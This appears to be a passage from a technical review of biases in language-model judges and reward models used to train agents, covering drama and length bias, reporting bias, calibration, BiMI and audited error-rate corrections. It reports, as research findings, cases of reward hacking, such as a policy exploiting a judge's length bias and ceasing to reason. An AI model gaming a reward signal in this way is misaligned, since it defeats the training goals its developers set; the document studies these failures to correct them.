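Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when they asked it to change something else and leave the rest alone. In one example, a reward model gave −7.6 to a misspelled film review that began with a vowel. When they asked GPT-4o to make the review begin with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The increase therefore doesn't show on its own that the reward model dislikes opening vowels.

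They solve this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original form, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again, had no spelling mistakes, and also scored −5.6, so the measured effect of the vowel is correctly zero. In a larger test, the team added spelling mistakes to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite became steadily less accurate.

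Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the intended change. Spelling corrections satisfy the first assumption because the model makes them either way. Edits for drama probably violate it, because a model will tend to lengthen a caption when making it more dramatic and shorten it when making it plainer. A preference for length would then look like a preference for drama. The designer can reduce this problem by keeping the number of words the same.

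*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing test of how drama affects judges. The team took pairs of answers that people had ranked and used a language model to remove a surface feature from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They then measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. The features included emotional tone, as in "It is wonderful and exciting that…", and concreteness, meaning specific figures and technical terms. The table gives that share for five of the 18 judges, all older models.

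| Judge | Emotional tone | Concreteness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 4.7% | 7.9% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus-7B | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.2% |

Emotional wording rarely misled the stronger judges, and length misled them more often. Some of the changed verdicts are due to chance. Across the study's twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, whereas GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 and 118, respectively.

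Two people checked 100 of the edited pairs and found that the better answer was still better in 97. However, Zhou and colleagues had first discarded every pair for which a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer preferred the better answer. This removed edits that had changed the quality of an answer, but also any that had misled Gemini, so the test may understate how easily strong judges can be misled.

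These results are evidence against a strong preference for dramatic *wording* in good judges. They don't show whether a judge overvalues dramatic *events*, because a judge that doesn't favor an excited sentence about arithmetic could still overvalue a plain sentence about a dead wolf.

### Changing what the agent did

For agents, the best evidence comes from editing the behavior itself. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and a script that handles every case correctly. A program then added one fault to a correct run, such as paying a refund without checking the customer's eligibility. For four of the six fault types, the agent's final reply stayed exactly the same.

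A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in each of these four types. It flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from fault-free ones. The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one.

Part of that improvement came from changing what the judge was asked. When the judge saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply, it flagged faulty runs at a rate 69 percentage points higher than matching correct runs. When it was asked to check each step, the difference was 100 points. A designer who wants the judge to respond to consequences should therefore both include them in the record and ask about them.

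Comparing an edited version with the unedited original is just as useful for captions. If a judge gives a low score to "The fire goes out at midnight", the designer can learn little from it without knowing the judge's score for the original caption, in which the fire burns until dawn.

*BabelJudge* (2026) describes nine such edits for agent trajectories. One pads a run with extra steps to test whether the judge prefers the longer version. That preference would resemble the bias toward longer messages that Klissarov and colleagues noticed but didn't measure.

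### Training a judge on edited pairs

Edited pairs can also teach a reward model which differences should matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrote answers to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version.

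The rewrites also changed other features, such as length. To keep the reward model from learning to reward those features, the team attached the same two answers to an unrelated question and labeled the pair a tie. Neither answer helps with that question, so differences in style shouldn't affect the score. The method doesn't require anyone to list the misleading features in advance. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

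In the wolf-and-fire example, the designer could pair a fire that lasts until dawn with one that dies at midnight and label the first as better. The designer could also pair "You kill the wolf" with "You add wood" under the goal of sorting a spice rack and label them a tie. Training on many such ties could teach the judge to stop rewarding kills regardless of the goal. But a language model still chooses which qualities matter, and it may omit the same unstated ones that it omits from written success conditions.

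Other methods work on the reward model directly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that true counterfactual answers are hard to create. For example, it's nearly impossible to cut an answer from 100 words to 50 without changing anything else. Its method instead trains the reward model so that its scores are statistically independent of features such as length. This independence is necessary but not sufficient for the reward model to ignore length. Applying the method to drama would also be risky, because dramatic events sometimes do matter more, and scores independent of drama couldn't reflect that.

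*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that separates features that should affect the score from features that shouldn't. On answers to mathematics problems, its scores hardly varied with length, whereas the reward models it was compared with clearly preferred shorter answers. A fixed penalty for length would have made those models worse, so a designer should measure the direction of a bias before correcting it.

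Zhou and colleagues' attempt to train the bias away shows how a correction can go too far. They added wrong answers with appealing surface features to the training data of a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. The edits overturned 10.8% of this judge's correct verdicts, compared with 20.7% for a judge trained the same way without these examples. But the correction also lowered accuracy on all four general tests, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points.

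But the trained judge was right on 77.4% of the edited pairs and only 72.1% of the originals. The edits always add the feature to the worse answer, in both training and testing, so the judge may have learned to distrust the feature instead of ignoring it. An agent with such a judge could lose reward for killing a wolf that was about to attack. Adding the features to good and bad answers equally often would remove this shortcut.

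### Asking the same question several times

Lin also developed a correction for unreliable answers and tested it by training agents on the resulting rewards. The method asks a language model several times which of two consecutive states is closer to the goal. If c is the share of answers that favor state A, the Bradley–Terry formula fits that pair best when the predicted probability of choosing A equals c. The gap between the two scores is then

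score(A) − score(B) = ln[c / (1 − c)]

If the answers split evenly, c is 0.5 and the gap is 0. At 90% agreement the gap is 2.2, and at full agreement training makes the gap as large as it can. The agent's reward for each step is the score of the new state minus the score of the old one, so the reward is zero when the model's answers about a step split evenly.

Collecting several rankings per pair works well against random errors. Lin took correct rankings for a grid world with two locked doors and flipped 40% of them at random. Agents learned almost nothing from one ranking per pair, but came close to the best possible result with ten independently corrupted rankings. The method also helped with real errors from Mixtral, a fairly weak open model. Agents trained on five answers per pair learned faster than agents trained on one in all four environments Lin tried.

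Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't correct a consistent preference for drama. If the judge picks the wolf over the fire nine times out of ten, asking a hundred times only confirms the gap of 2.2. The method gives the largest rewards where the judge is most confident, even when the judge is wrong. Lin saw a possible case with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should learn to move forward without falling. The prompt asked the language models to compare the robot's speed, and Lin suspects that the weaker models rewarded going faster instead of simply going forward. That test used one answer per pair, but repeating the question wouldn't correct a preference that the prompt encourages.

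Mohammadi's results show how consistent such errors can be. One type of fault added one of four invented promises to the agent's reply. The judge that checked each step always flagged one of these promises but flagged only one of the 42 faults that used the other three. A majority vote over three answers brought no measurable improvement.

Repeating the query could help more if the designer also varied the captions. Half of the queries could describe the wolf vividly and the fire plainly, and the other half could do the reverse. If the judge chooses whichever event has the vivid caption, its answers will split evenly and the reward for drama will disappear. None of these researchers has tried this. It would remove only the effect of wording, so a judge that rates hunters as likely to survive would still choose the wolf under both descriptions.

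## Recalibrating scores by how often events occur

Rewording a caption removes the effect of vivid language, but a judge can also overrate an event because writers mention it often. If text mentions wolves far more than firewood, a designer could measure that imbalance and divide the scores by it. This recalibration happens after the judge has given its scores and often requires little more than counting.

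But the designer has to decide whether to count how often text mentions an event, how often it happens in the environment, or how often the judge rewards it. The three can be very different, as in these invented numbers for the winter camp.

| | Killing a wolf | Feeding the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in a million sentences about winter camps | 400 | 50 |
| Share of the agent's steps on which it happens | 1% | 20% |
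| Share of the agent's steps on which the judge rewards it | 2% | 20% |

Text mentions killing a wolf eight times as often as feeding the fire, but the agent feeds the fire twenty times as often as it kills a wolf. This mismatch is reporting bias. Separately, at least half of the judge's rewards for kills are false positives. A correction that uses the wrong row can make the rewards worse.

### Correcting beliefs about what happens

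The mismatch between text and environment has a standard correction, which follows from Bayes' rule. Let x be what the judge reads and e an event that might explain it. A model that learned from text will believe

P_text(e | x) ∝ P(x | e) · P_text(e)

where ∝ means that one computes the right side for every possible event and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The same rule holds in the environment, with the environment's own frequencies:

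P_env(e | x) ∝ P(x | e) · P_env(e)

If an event produces the same evidence in both worlds, the factor P(x | e) is the same in both lines, and eliminating it gives

P_env(e | x) ∝ P_text(e | x) · P_env(e) / P_text(e)

Suppose the caption is "Something moves in the dark beyond the camp", and the judge assigns a probability of 70% to a wolf and 30% to the wind. In stories, wolves and wind each cause half of such movements. In the game, wolves cause 5% and wind 95%. The corrected weights are 0.7 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.07 for the wolf and 0.3 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.57 for the wind. After normalizing, the probability of a wolf drops to 11%, so the judge has less reason to reward an agent for charging into the dark with a spear.

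The designer can estimate P_env by counting events in the environment's logs, and should recount as the policy changes. P_text is harder to estimate because people can describe one event in many ways. Using a language model's probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. Kauf and colleagues found that the probability a model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's surface features as well as on how plausible the event is. They also found that these probabilities are less consistent across synonymous sentences than across active and passive versions of one sentence. The designer would have to add up the probabilities of many wordings of each event.

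Text is a poor source for P_env, even when no logs are available. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) counted the colors of objects in Wikipedia and in labeled photographs, and compared both counts with people's judgments. For objects with one typical color, the most frequent color in the photographs matched people's judgments 80% of the time, versus 36% for Wikipedia. The most frequent color for penguins in Wikipedia was blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin.

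### Why better beliefs may leave the ranking unchanged

Even with perfect counts, this correction may not change which behavior the judge ranks higher. In the earlier example, the judge's estimates of survival, based on adventure stories, were 70% for hunters and 40% for fire-tenders. If 60% of all characters in such stories survive but only 30% of the agents in the game do, the formula lowers those estimates to 40% and 16%. The judge still ranks hunting above tending the fire, although the true survival rates are 20% for hunters and 80% for fire-tenders.

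The correction can't change the order of the scores, because it multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor whatever the agent did. To reverse the order, the designer would need separate survival rates for hunters and fire-tenders, and with those rates the designer wouldn't need the judge's estimate.

A designer could instead multiply the *score* of each event by P_env/P_text. With the numbers in the table, the fire would score far higher than the wolf, but only by luck, because neither how often an event happens nor how often people write about it directly measures how much it helps. Mistyped commands are also common in games and almost absent from stories, so the same rule would inflate their reward, although Motif's judge sensibly ranked them near the bottom.

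### Measuring what the model leans toward

A designer can skip the phrase counts by measuring which answers the model favors when given no relevant text. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed a simple way to do this, called contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use*. They had found that GPT-3 favors answers that are common in its training text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The model tended to choose a topic more often if the topic's name was more common on the web (r = 0.67).

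Reward models have a similar bias. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten of them to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that the models overvalued frequent words and fragments. Some of these high scores may be deserved, since "love" is both common and a sensible answer.

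Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-3's lean by keeping the prompt but replacing the input with something empty, such as "N/A". With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 answered "Positive" to the empty input with probability 61.8%. They then divided the probability of each answer to a real input by that answer's baseline probability. If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, the adjusted scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the verdict changes to slightly negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

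This is the correction from Bayes' rule with P_env set equal for all answers. A designer could apply it by giving the judge an empty trajectory and measuring how readily it reports success. That would reduce the leniency common in cheaper judges. But equal frequencies are the wrong target if most attempts fail. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), on judges that favor certain scores whatever the input, describes taking the target frequencies from ground-truth scores instead.

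Empty inputs can also be misleading. According to *Batch Calibration* (2023), a model deciding whether a sentence answers a question leans toward "yes" when both are "N/A", probably because the two match. A judge that compares a task with a trajectory could do the same when both are empty. The designer would then correct for a leniency that the judge doesn't show on real trajectories.

These methods correct a judge's bias toward an answer, such as "success", but not a bias toward a kind of event. If the judge gives the hunt a 90% probability of success and the fire 30%, dividing by the baseline lowers both scores but still ranks the hunt higher. Any curve that adjusts a score using only the score itself has the same limitation, even if it is fitted to human ratings.

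### A separate baseline for every event

Pointwise mutual information can change the order, because it gives every event its own baseline. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, used it for multiple-choice questions. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model gives this phrase a low probability because it is rare and because "bathtub", which isn't among the options, takes up much of the probability. Holtzman and colleagues therefore score an answer by how much the question raises its probability:

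score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | short neutral phrase)

The neutral phrase is usually the end of the question, so that the same kind of text would follow it. To judge behavior with this method, a designer could give the model "The agent survived the night because" and compare two continuations, using "because" alone as the neutral phrase. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | "it killed the wolf" | "it fed the fire" |
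|---|---|---|
| After the full sentence | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| After "because" alone | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 5 |

The kill is the more probable continuation, but mostly because it is probable after the word "because" in any sentence. Mentioning survival of the night makes the fire five times as likely and the kill only one and a half times as likely, so the fire gets the higher score.

The ratio worked better than the raw probability on most of the datasets that Holtzman and colleagues tried. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on a set of easy science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%. They name reporting bias as one of the problems the ratio should reduce, but acknowledge that it still inherits the model's biases. In the winter camp example, if stories regularly *credit* survival to the kill, the probability after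 the full sentence is also too high, and the division doesn't remove the error.

Dividing by a small baseline also inflates the scores of rare answers. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) uses a milder version that raises the baseline to a power β before dividing, where β = 0 means no correction and β = 1 means full correction. At β = 0.5, the wolf and the fire nearly tie, at 0.21 and 0.22. The choice of β therefore determines which behavior scores higher, and the designer can find the right value only by testing on examples with known answers.

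The full correction can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested it on a vision-language model that strongly preferred longer options. In one setting, the model was right 93.4% of the time when the correct option was the longer one and 26.6% when it was the shorter one. Scoring by mutual information raised accuracy for short correct options and lowered it for long ones, so the average gain was small or negative. Dividing by length had the same effect.

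### Separating what is present from what people mention

All of these corrections use one baseline per event or answer, but whether people mention something depends on the situation. For example, people mention that a motor scooter is yellow but not that bananas are. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) built this dependence into an image classifier that learned from captions. In the paper's data, people mentioned the most underreported kind of object in only about half of the pictures that contained it.

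An ordinary classifier that learns from captions predicts what people would write, and so it copies their omissions. Misra and colleagues split the prediction into two parts, one for whether the thing is in the image and one for whether people would mention it:

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent)

If an image has a 90% chance of containing a bicycle and people mention such bicycles half the time, the predicted probability of a mention is 45%, assuming nobody mentions absent bicycles. An ordinary classifier would output only the 45%, while the split model can also output the 90%. It learned both probabilities from captions alone, without anyone labeling which unmentioned objects were present.

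The split raised average precision at detecting objects from 63.7 to 66.8, about a quarter of the way to the 76.3 reached by a model that learned from complete labels. The part about mentioning needed the image as input. On a related test, predicting which words a caption contains, the full model raised precision from 34.0 to 36.3, while a version with one fixed mention rate per word reached only 34.3. This suggests that correcting an agent's rewards with a single ratio for "feeding the fire" may work poorly, since a writer would surely mention the fire on the night it nearly went out.

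For agents, the natural use would be to base rewards on how likely an event is to have happened, rather than how likely a caption is to mention it. The model still couldn't detect events that captions never mention, because it would have no examples to learn from. Even if it detected every log added to a fire, someone would still have to decide how much reward each log should earn.

### Paying less for repeated events

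Counting within an episode addresses a different problem, that of the three wolves. Motif applies this rule to each message:

reward = r / N³ if r is at least the median, otherwise 0

Here r is the reward model's score after Klissarov and colleagues subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, and N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. They set the exponent β to 3, so the second appearance earns an eighth of the full reward and the third a twenty-seventh.

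For the three wolves, the count reduces the total from 2.7 to 0.9 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/27), or about 1.05. The total never exceeds 1.09, however many wolves the agent kills. The environment's reward for survival then needs only 1.3 times the weight of the judge's reward to make the fire the better choice. Without the count, that weight had to exceed 14.5 for ten wolves.

Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent and the cutoff and found that the game score changed little over a wide range. The exception was an exponent of zero, which removes the count. The judge encouraged the agent to seek out armor and weapons, which is normally good play, but the agent had no action for using them in this version of the game and ended up chasing them in endless loops.

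The cutoff at the median also removes penalties. Messages about kicking the kitten or collapsing under a heavy load had the lowest scores, but after the cutoff they get zero, the same as a dull message. Klissarov and colleagues accept losing this distinction in exchange for less noise.

The count reduces the reward for repeating an event, whether the repetition exploits the reward or keeps the agent alive. The test on the game score wasn't designed to reveal this problem. Suppose the fire needs wood eight times a night and the judge gives 0.3 each time. Without the count, a night of tending the fire earns 2.4 and killing one wolf earns 0.9, so the agent tends the fire. With the count, the eight feedings earn about 0.36 in total, so the agent goes after the wolf.

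### Subtracting how often the reward fires

Huang and colleagues proposed the BiMI reward after finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives. BiMI uses a different count, namely how often the judge's signal fires across the agent's recent behavior. It changes the rewards of the CLIP-based judges in three ways.

It replaces the similarity score with a yes or no. Huang and colleagues collected trajectories that really did fulfill their instructions, looked at the scores these received, and aimed for a threshold that at least 90% of them would pass. (Their printed pseudocode takes the 90th percentile of these scores, which would reject nine out of ten. The judges recognized about 95% or more of the correct test pairs, so the experiments probably used a lower threshold.)

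It also gives a reward only once per instruction. The original judges gave rewards at every step until the total for an instruction reached 2, so an agent could earn the full amount from many near misses.

Finally, it subtracts the signal's firing rate, which is the share of steps on which the signal passed the threshold during the previous round of training:

reward = 1 − firing rate if the score passes the threshold, otherwise 0

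Huang and colleagues derive this from mutual information, simplifying the formula for stability. They reason that a signal that is always present carries little information. If the judge detects "climbing the ladder" whatever the agent is doing, the reward for it should shrink.

The table shows their results with the judge that looks at a single frame. The scores combine the success rates on all subtasks, and each column has its own scale.

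| Reward | Minigrid | Montezuma's Revenge | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment only | 24.9 | 0.151 | 16.8 |
| With the original judge | 12.4 | 0.142 | 9.40 |
| With threshold and single payment | 31.2 | 0.137 | 10.7 |
| With full BiMI | 37.5 | 0.162 | 7.95 |
| With novelty reward, no judge | 55.5 | 0.174 | 19.7 |
| With full BiMI and novelty reward | 57.7 | 0.267 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, BiMI tripled the score, and the judge went from hurting the agent to helping it. But three quarters of that gain came from using a threshold and giving the reward only once. Subtracting the firing rate added 6.3 points, which is less than the spread between runs. In Crafter, the subtraction lowered the score from 10.7 to 7.95, which is below the score with the original judge. With a second judge, which uses several frames, there was again a small gain in Minigrid and a loss in Crafter.

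These gains look smaller when compared with the novelty-seeking agent, which did almost as well in Minigrid without any judge. In Crafter, every agent with a judge did worse than the agent with none. Combining a judge with novelty-seeking clearly beat using either alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. *MARVL* (2026), on rewards for robot arms, states that BiMI has not effectively solved the problem of false positives.

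A strict threshold is the best supported part of the method, and it also works with newer judges. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model judging robot videos was too optimistic when it answered yes or no. Accepting a trajectory only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in a sample of 40 human-labeled trajectories.

### When the correction penalizes useful routines

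Huang and colleagues attribute the loss in Crafter to the subtraction. It reduces the reward for frequent events, such as drinking, which a player must do repeatedly to survive.

The winter camp has the same problem. The judge's signal fires on 2% of steps for kills and 20% for feeding the fire. If both pass the threshold, each would receive a reward of 1 without the subtraction, but with it the kill receives 0.98 and the feeding 0.80. The correction therefore favors killing the wolf, and this bias grows as the agent improves. An agent that learns to tend the fire on 40% of steps receives only 0.60 for it, while the judge's rare mistakes, such as rewarding a kill that never happened, still give almost the full reward.

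A high firing rate can mean that the judge is rewarding events that didn't happen, or that the agent is doing something necessary. To tell these apart, the designer has to compare the firing rate with how often the event actually happens. In the example, feeding happens on 20% of steps, so all of its rewards may be genuine. Kills happen on only 1% of steps, so at most half of the kill rewards can be genuine. Multiplying each reward by the largest share that could be genuine would give 1 for feeding and 0.5 for a kill. This corrects only for events that didn't happen, so it would miss a judge that correctly detects every kill but overvalues them all.

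### Comparing scores at equal outcomes

Length is much easier to measure than drama, and work on it offers a better way to separate bias from merit. A common way to correct a judge's preference for long answers is to estimate how much length affects the scores and subtract that effect. For example, *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) fits a regression that predicts the judge's score from a text's length and the method and model that produced it, then sets the length term to zero. This can also remove some deserved credit if longer texts are sometimes really better.

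Correcting a judge that has little bias left can increase its bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models whose training was already designed to remove length bias. For one of them, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, compared only answers with the same outcome to avoid removing deserved credit. They trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, and their judge was a network trained on automatically checked answers to predict whether a solution would be correct. Long solutions were more often wrong, so their lower scores were partly justified. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones also scored lower (a correlation of −0.43), which correctness can't explain. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the language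 model exploited this bias and stopped reasoning.

To correct the score, they checked 512 solutions and measured how the score changed with length, separately for correct and incorrect solutions. They subtracted only this length-related change, which left the gap between correct and incorrect solutions intact. They then converted the result into a reward of 1 or 0, choosing the cutoff so that the share of 1s equaled the share of correct solutions. The reward agreed with the checker on 93.4% of the 512 solutions.

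Subtracting the length effect and applying a cutoff were both necessary. When the length effect was subtracted but the score stayed continuous, the policy exploited the remaining dependence on length, and its answers drifted longer or shorter depending on the strength of the correction. The policy outperformed a model trained with checked answers at first, but then lost the gain. With the cutoff, it matched that model without using any checked answers during this stage of training. Raising a score further above the cutoff adds no reward, so training doesn't favor it.

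The same comparison would work for drama, although nobody seems to have tried it. Suppose that nights the agent survived score 0.9 on average if it killed a wolf and 0.5 if it didn't, and that the gap is the same for nights it didn't survive. If the score is supposed to measure survival, that 0.4 gap is skew, and the designer can subtract it from the score of every night with a kill. Unlike BiMI's subtraction, this correction doesn't depend on how often the agent kills wolves or feeds the fire.

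The correction requires knowing how a few hundred nights actually ended. Li and colleagues could have a program check their outcomes, because mathematics problems have answers to compare with. They also had to fit the correction to their particular policy and judge. The best cutoff ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 across nine versions of the same judge saved during training, so a designer who replaces the judge has to measure the cutoff again.

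## Human audits and the corrections they allow

If no program can check how a trajectory ended, a person has to. In an audit, people label a sample of trajectories as successes or failures, and the designer compares their labels with the judge's verdicts to find the judge's error rates. The designer can then use those rates to correct the rewards for the trajectories that nobody labeled.

The usual correction takes one line of arithmetic, but it does not reduce salience skew unless the designer measures error rates separately for each kind of behavior.

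### Drawing and labeling the sample

The designer samples runs at random from the current policy, including runs the judge rejected, because checking only accepted runs would miss useful behavior that the judge turned down. If the designer samples accepted and rejected runs at different rates, each label has to be weighted by the number of runs it represents.

Suppose the judge accepted 900 runs and rejected 100, and auditors check 50 of each. Each accepted run in the sample stands for 18 runs, and each rejected one for 2. If 10 of the accepted runs and 40 of the rejected ones are failures, the judge accepted an estimated 180 of 260 failures, or 69%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10 of 50 failures, or 20%.

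With such weights, auditors can concentrate on suspicious cases. Sun and colleagues found that for 99% of trajectories, at least one judge in their pool gave the right verdict. So when one judge is wrong, another usually disagrees, which makes disagreements a good place to look for errors.

Auditors should label each trajectory before they see the judge's verdict, because annotators who saw the Universal Verifier's reasons changed many of their labels. Auditors also need a written standard for borderline cases. For example, Sun and colleagues told their annotators to fail any run in which the agent had not obtained or verified its answer through the environment, even if the answer was correct.

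Three annotators independently labeled each of Sun and colleagues' trajectories after reading every screenshot, thought and action. Unanimous labels were final. When the annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers reviewed the trajectory together and chose the label. The whole process, including a further check of the hard cases, took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes for each of the 1,019 trajectories in the final set. At that rate, labeling all 51,200 judgments of a modest training run would take about 40,000 hours.

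Small audits take much less work, but they leave the judge's error rates very uncertain. On the 40 hand-labeled robot trajectories in *VLAW*, the judge, answering yes or no, accepted 8 of 18 failures and rejected 7 of 22 successes. The 95% interval is about 25% to 66% for its false positive rate and 16% to 53% for its false negative rate. The sample is large enough to show that the judge accepts many failures, but too small to rule out that its verdicts are unrelated to success.

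### From error rates to a corrected reward

Let r\* be the true outcome of a run, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let r̃ be the judge's verdict. The false positive rate e₋ is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate e₊ is the share of successful runs that it rejects. (The sign refers to the true outcome, not to the verdict.)

A failed run then receives a reward of e₋ on average, and a successful run receives 1 − e₊. One equation covers both cases:

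average of r̃ = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋) × r\*

Solving for r\* and using the verdict in place of its average gives the corrected reward:

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

For example, if the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, the denominator is 0.7. An accepted run gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14, and a rejected run gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. Failed runs now average the correct reward of 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, and successful runs average the correct reward of 1.

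The denominator measures how much the judge's verdict depends on the outcome. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts failures as often as successes, and negative for one that accepts failures more often. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies the remaining noise.

The correction makes each reward right on average only if the judge's errors depend only on whether the run succeeded. Salience skew violates that assumption because a skewed judge accepts dramatic failures more readily than dull ones.

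### One pair of error rates keeps the wrong order

Suppose an agent in the winter camp spends each day either hunting the wolf or tending the fire, and the judge decides from the record whether the agent will survive the night. The error rates in this table are invented.

| | Wolf days | Fire days |
|---|---|---|
| Agent survives | 20% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| False negative rate | 0.05 | 0.40 |
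| Judge accepts | 67% | 50% |
| Corrected average, pooled error rates | 1.0 | 0 |
| Corrected average, separate error rates | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The designer audits 100 wolf days and 100 fire days, then pools the error rates. The agent dies on 80 wolf days, of which the judge accepts 48, and on 20 fire days, of which it accepts 2, so the pooled false positive rate is 50/100 = 0.50. The agent survives on 20 wolf days, of which the judge rejects 1, and on 80 fire days, of which it rejects 32, so the pooled false negative rate is 33/100 = 0.33.

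The denominator is then 0.17, so the corrected averages are (0.67 − 0.50)/0.17 = 1.0 for wolf days and (0.50 − 0.50)/0.17 = 0 for fire days. The agent still prefers the wolf, and the gap has grown from 0.17 to 1. More labels wouldn't help, because subtracting the same number from both averages and dividing both by the same positive number can't change their order.

With separate rates for wolf and fire days, the corrected average is (0.67 − 0.60)/0.35 = 0.2 for wolf days and (0.50 − 0.10)/0.50 = 0.8 for fire days, which exactly match the survival rates. An accepted wolf day now receives a reward of 1.14 and an accepted fire day 1.80, because acceptance is much better evidence of survival on a fire day.

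Auditors therefore have to stratify the trajectories, which means dividing them into groups, and measure the error rates in each group. The groups should depend on what the agent did, which a program can often determine from the environment's logs. Sorting trajectories by the judge's descriptions is risky because these may leave out the routine work that the judge undervalues.

The sample must also include uneventful stretches. For example, a designer who samples from NetHack's messages will never draw a turn that produced no message. Sampling from all time steps or from whole runs avoids this. When the judge scores single events, auditors can hardly label how much one quiet turn contributed, but they can label how runs with many quiet turns ended.

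Stratifying multiplies the labeling time. Measuring a rate to within about 10 percentage points can take up to 96 labeled cases with the relevant outcome. The agent fails on only a fifth of fire days, so finding 96 failures means labeling about 480 fire days. At 47 minutes per day labeled, measuring one error rate for one group takes about 380 hours. The designer will have time to audit only a few groups and should choose those where skew seems most likely.

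### The corrected reward on real computers

Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents with the corrected reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026). Others had developed the formula earlier, and Cai and colleagues applied it in 2025 to automatic checkers that make both kinds of error.

Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in all. They set aside a third of the tasks to measure the judge's error rates against ground-truth labels, separately for each operating system. They trained an agent called UI-TARS on the rest and on tasks from three existing collections. The judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot, so it couldn't be misled by the agent's account of its work, but it also couldn't see the steps the agent had taken.

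They tested the agents on three separate benchmarks, one for each system. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
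| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The corrected reward did better in all six comparisons. The average gain was 5.1 percentage points with one agent per system and 1.6 points with a single agent. (The paper's conclusion that raw verdicts slightly lowered performance on OSWorld contradicts these results, in which they raised it by at least 10 points.)

Removing bias does not easily explain the gains. An agent trained on one system has one pair of error rates, so the correction only shifts and stretches its rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan note that this does not affect policy-gradient methods in expectation, though it can affect training stability in practice. The larger rewards may have helped by making the agent learn faster. Chance may also have contributed, since the results give only one success rate for each setup, without error bars.

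The error rates on Linux show how large the stretch can be. Sumyk and Kosovan's published proportions correspond to 840 tasks, on which the judge accepted 103 of 405 failures and rejected 226 of 435 successes, so it was right only 61% of the time. These error rates give a denominator of about 0.23, which makes the corrected reward 3.3 for an accepted run and −1.1 for a rejected one. Even with 840 labels, the 95% interval for the denominator runs from about 0.16 to 0.29, so the correct stretch factor could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 6.

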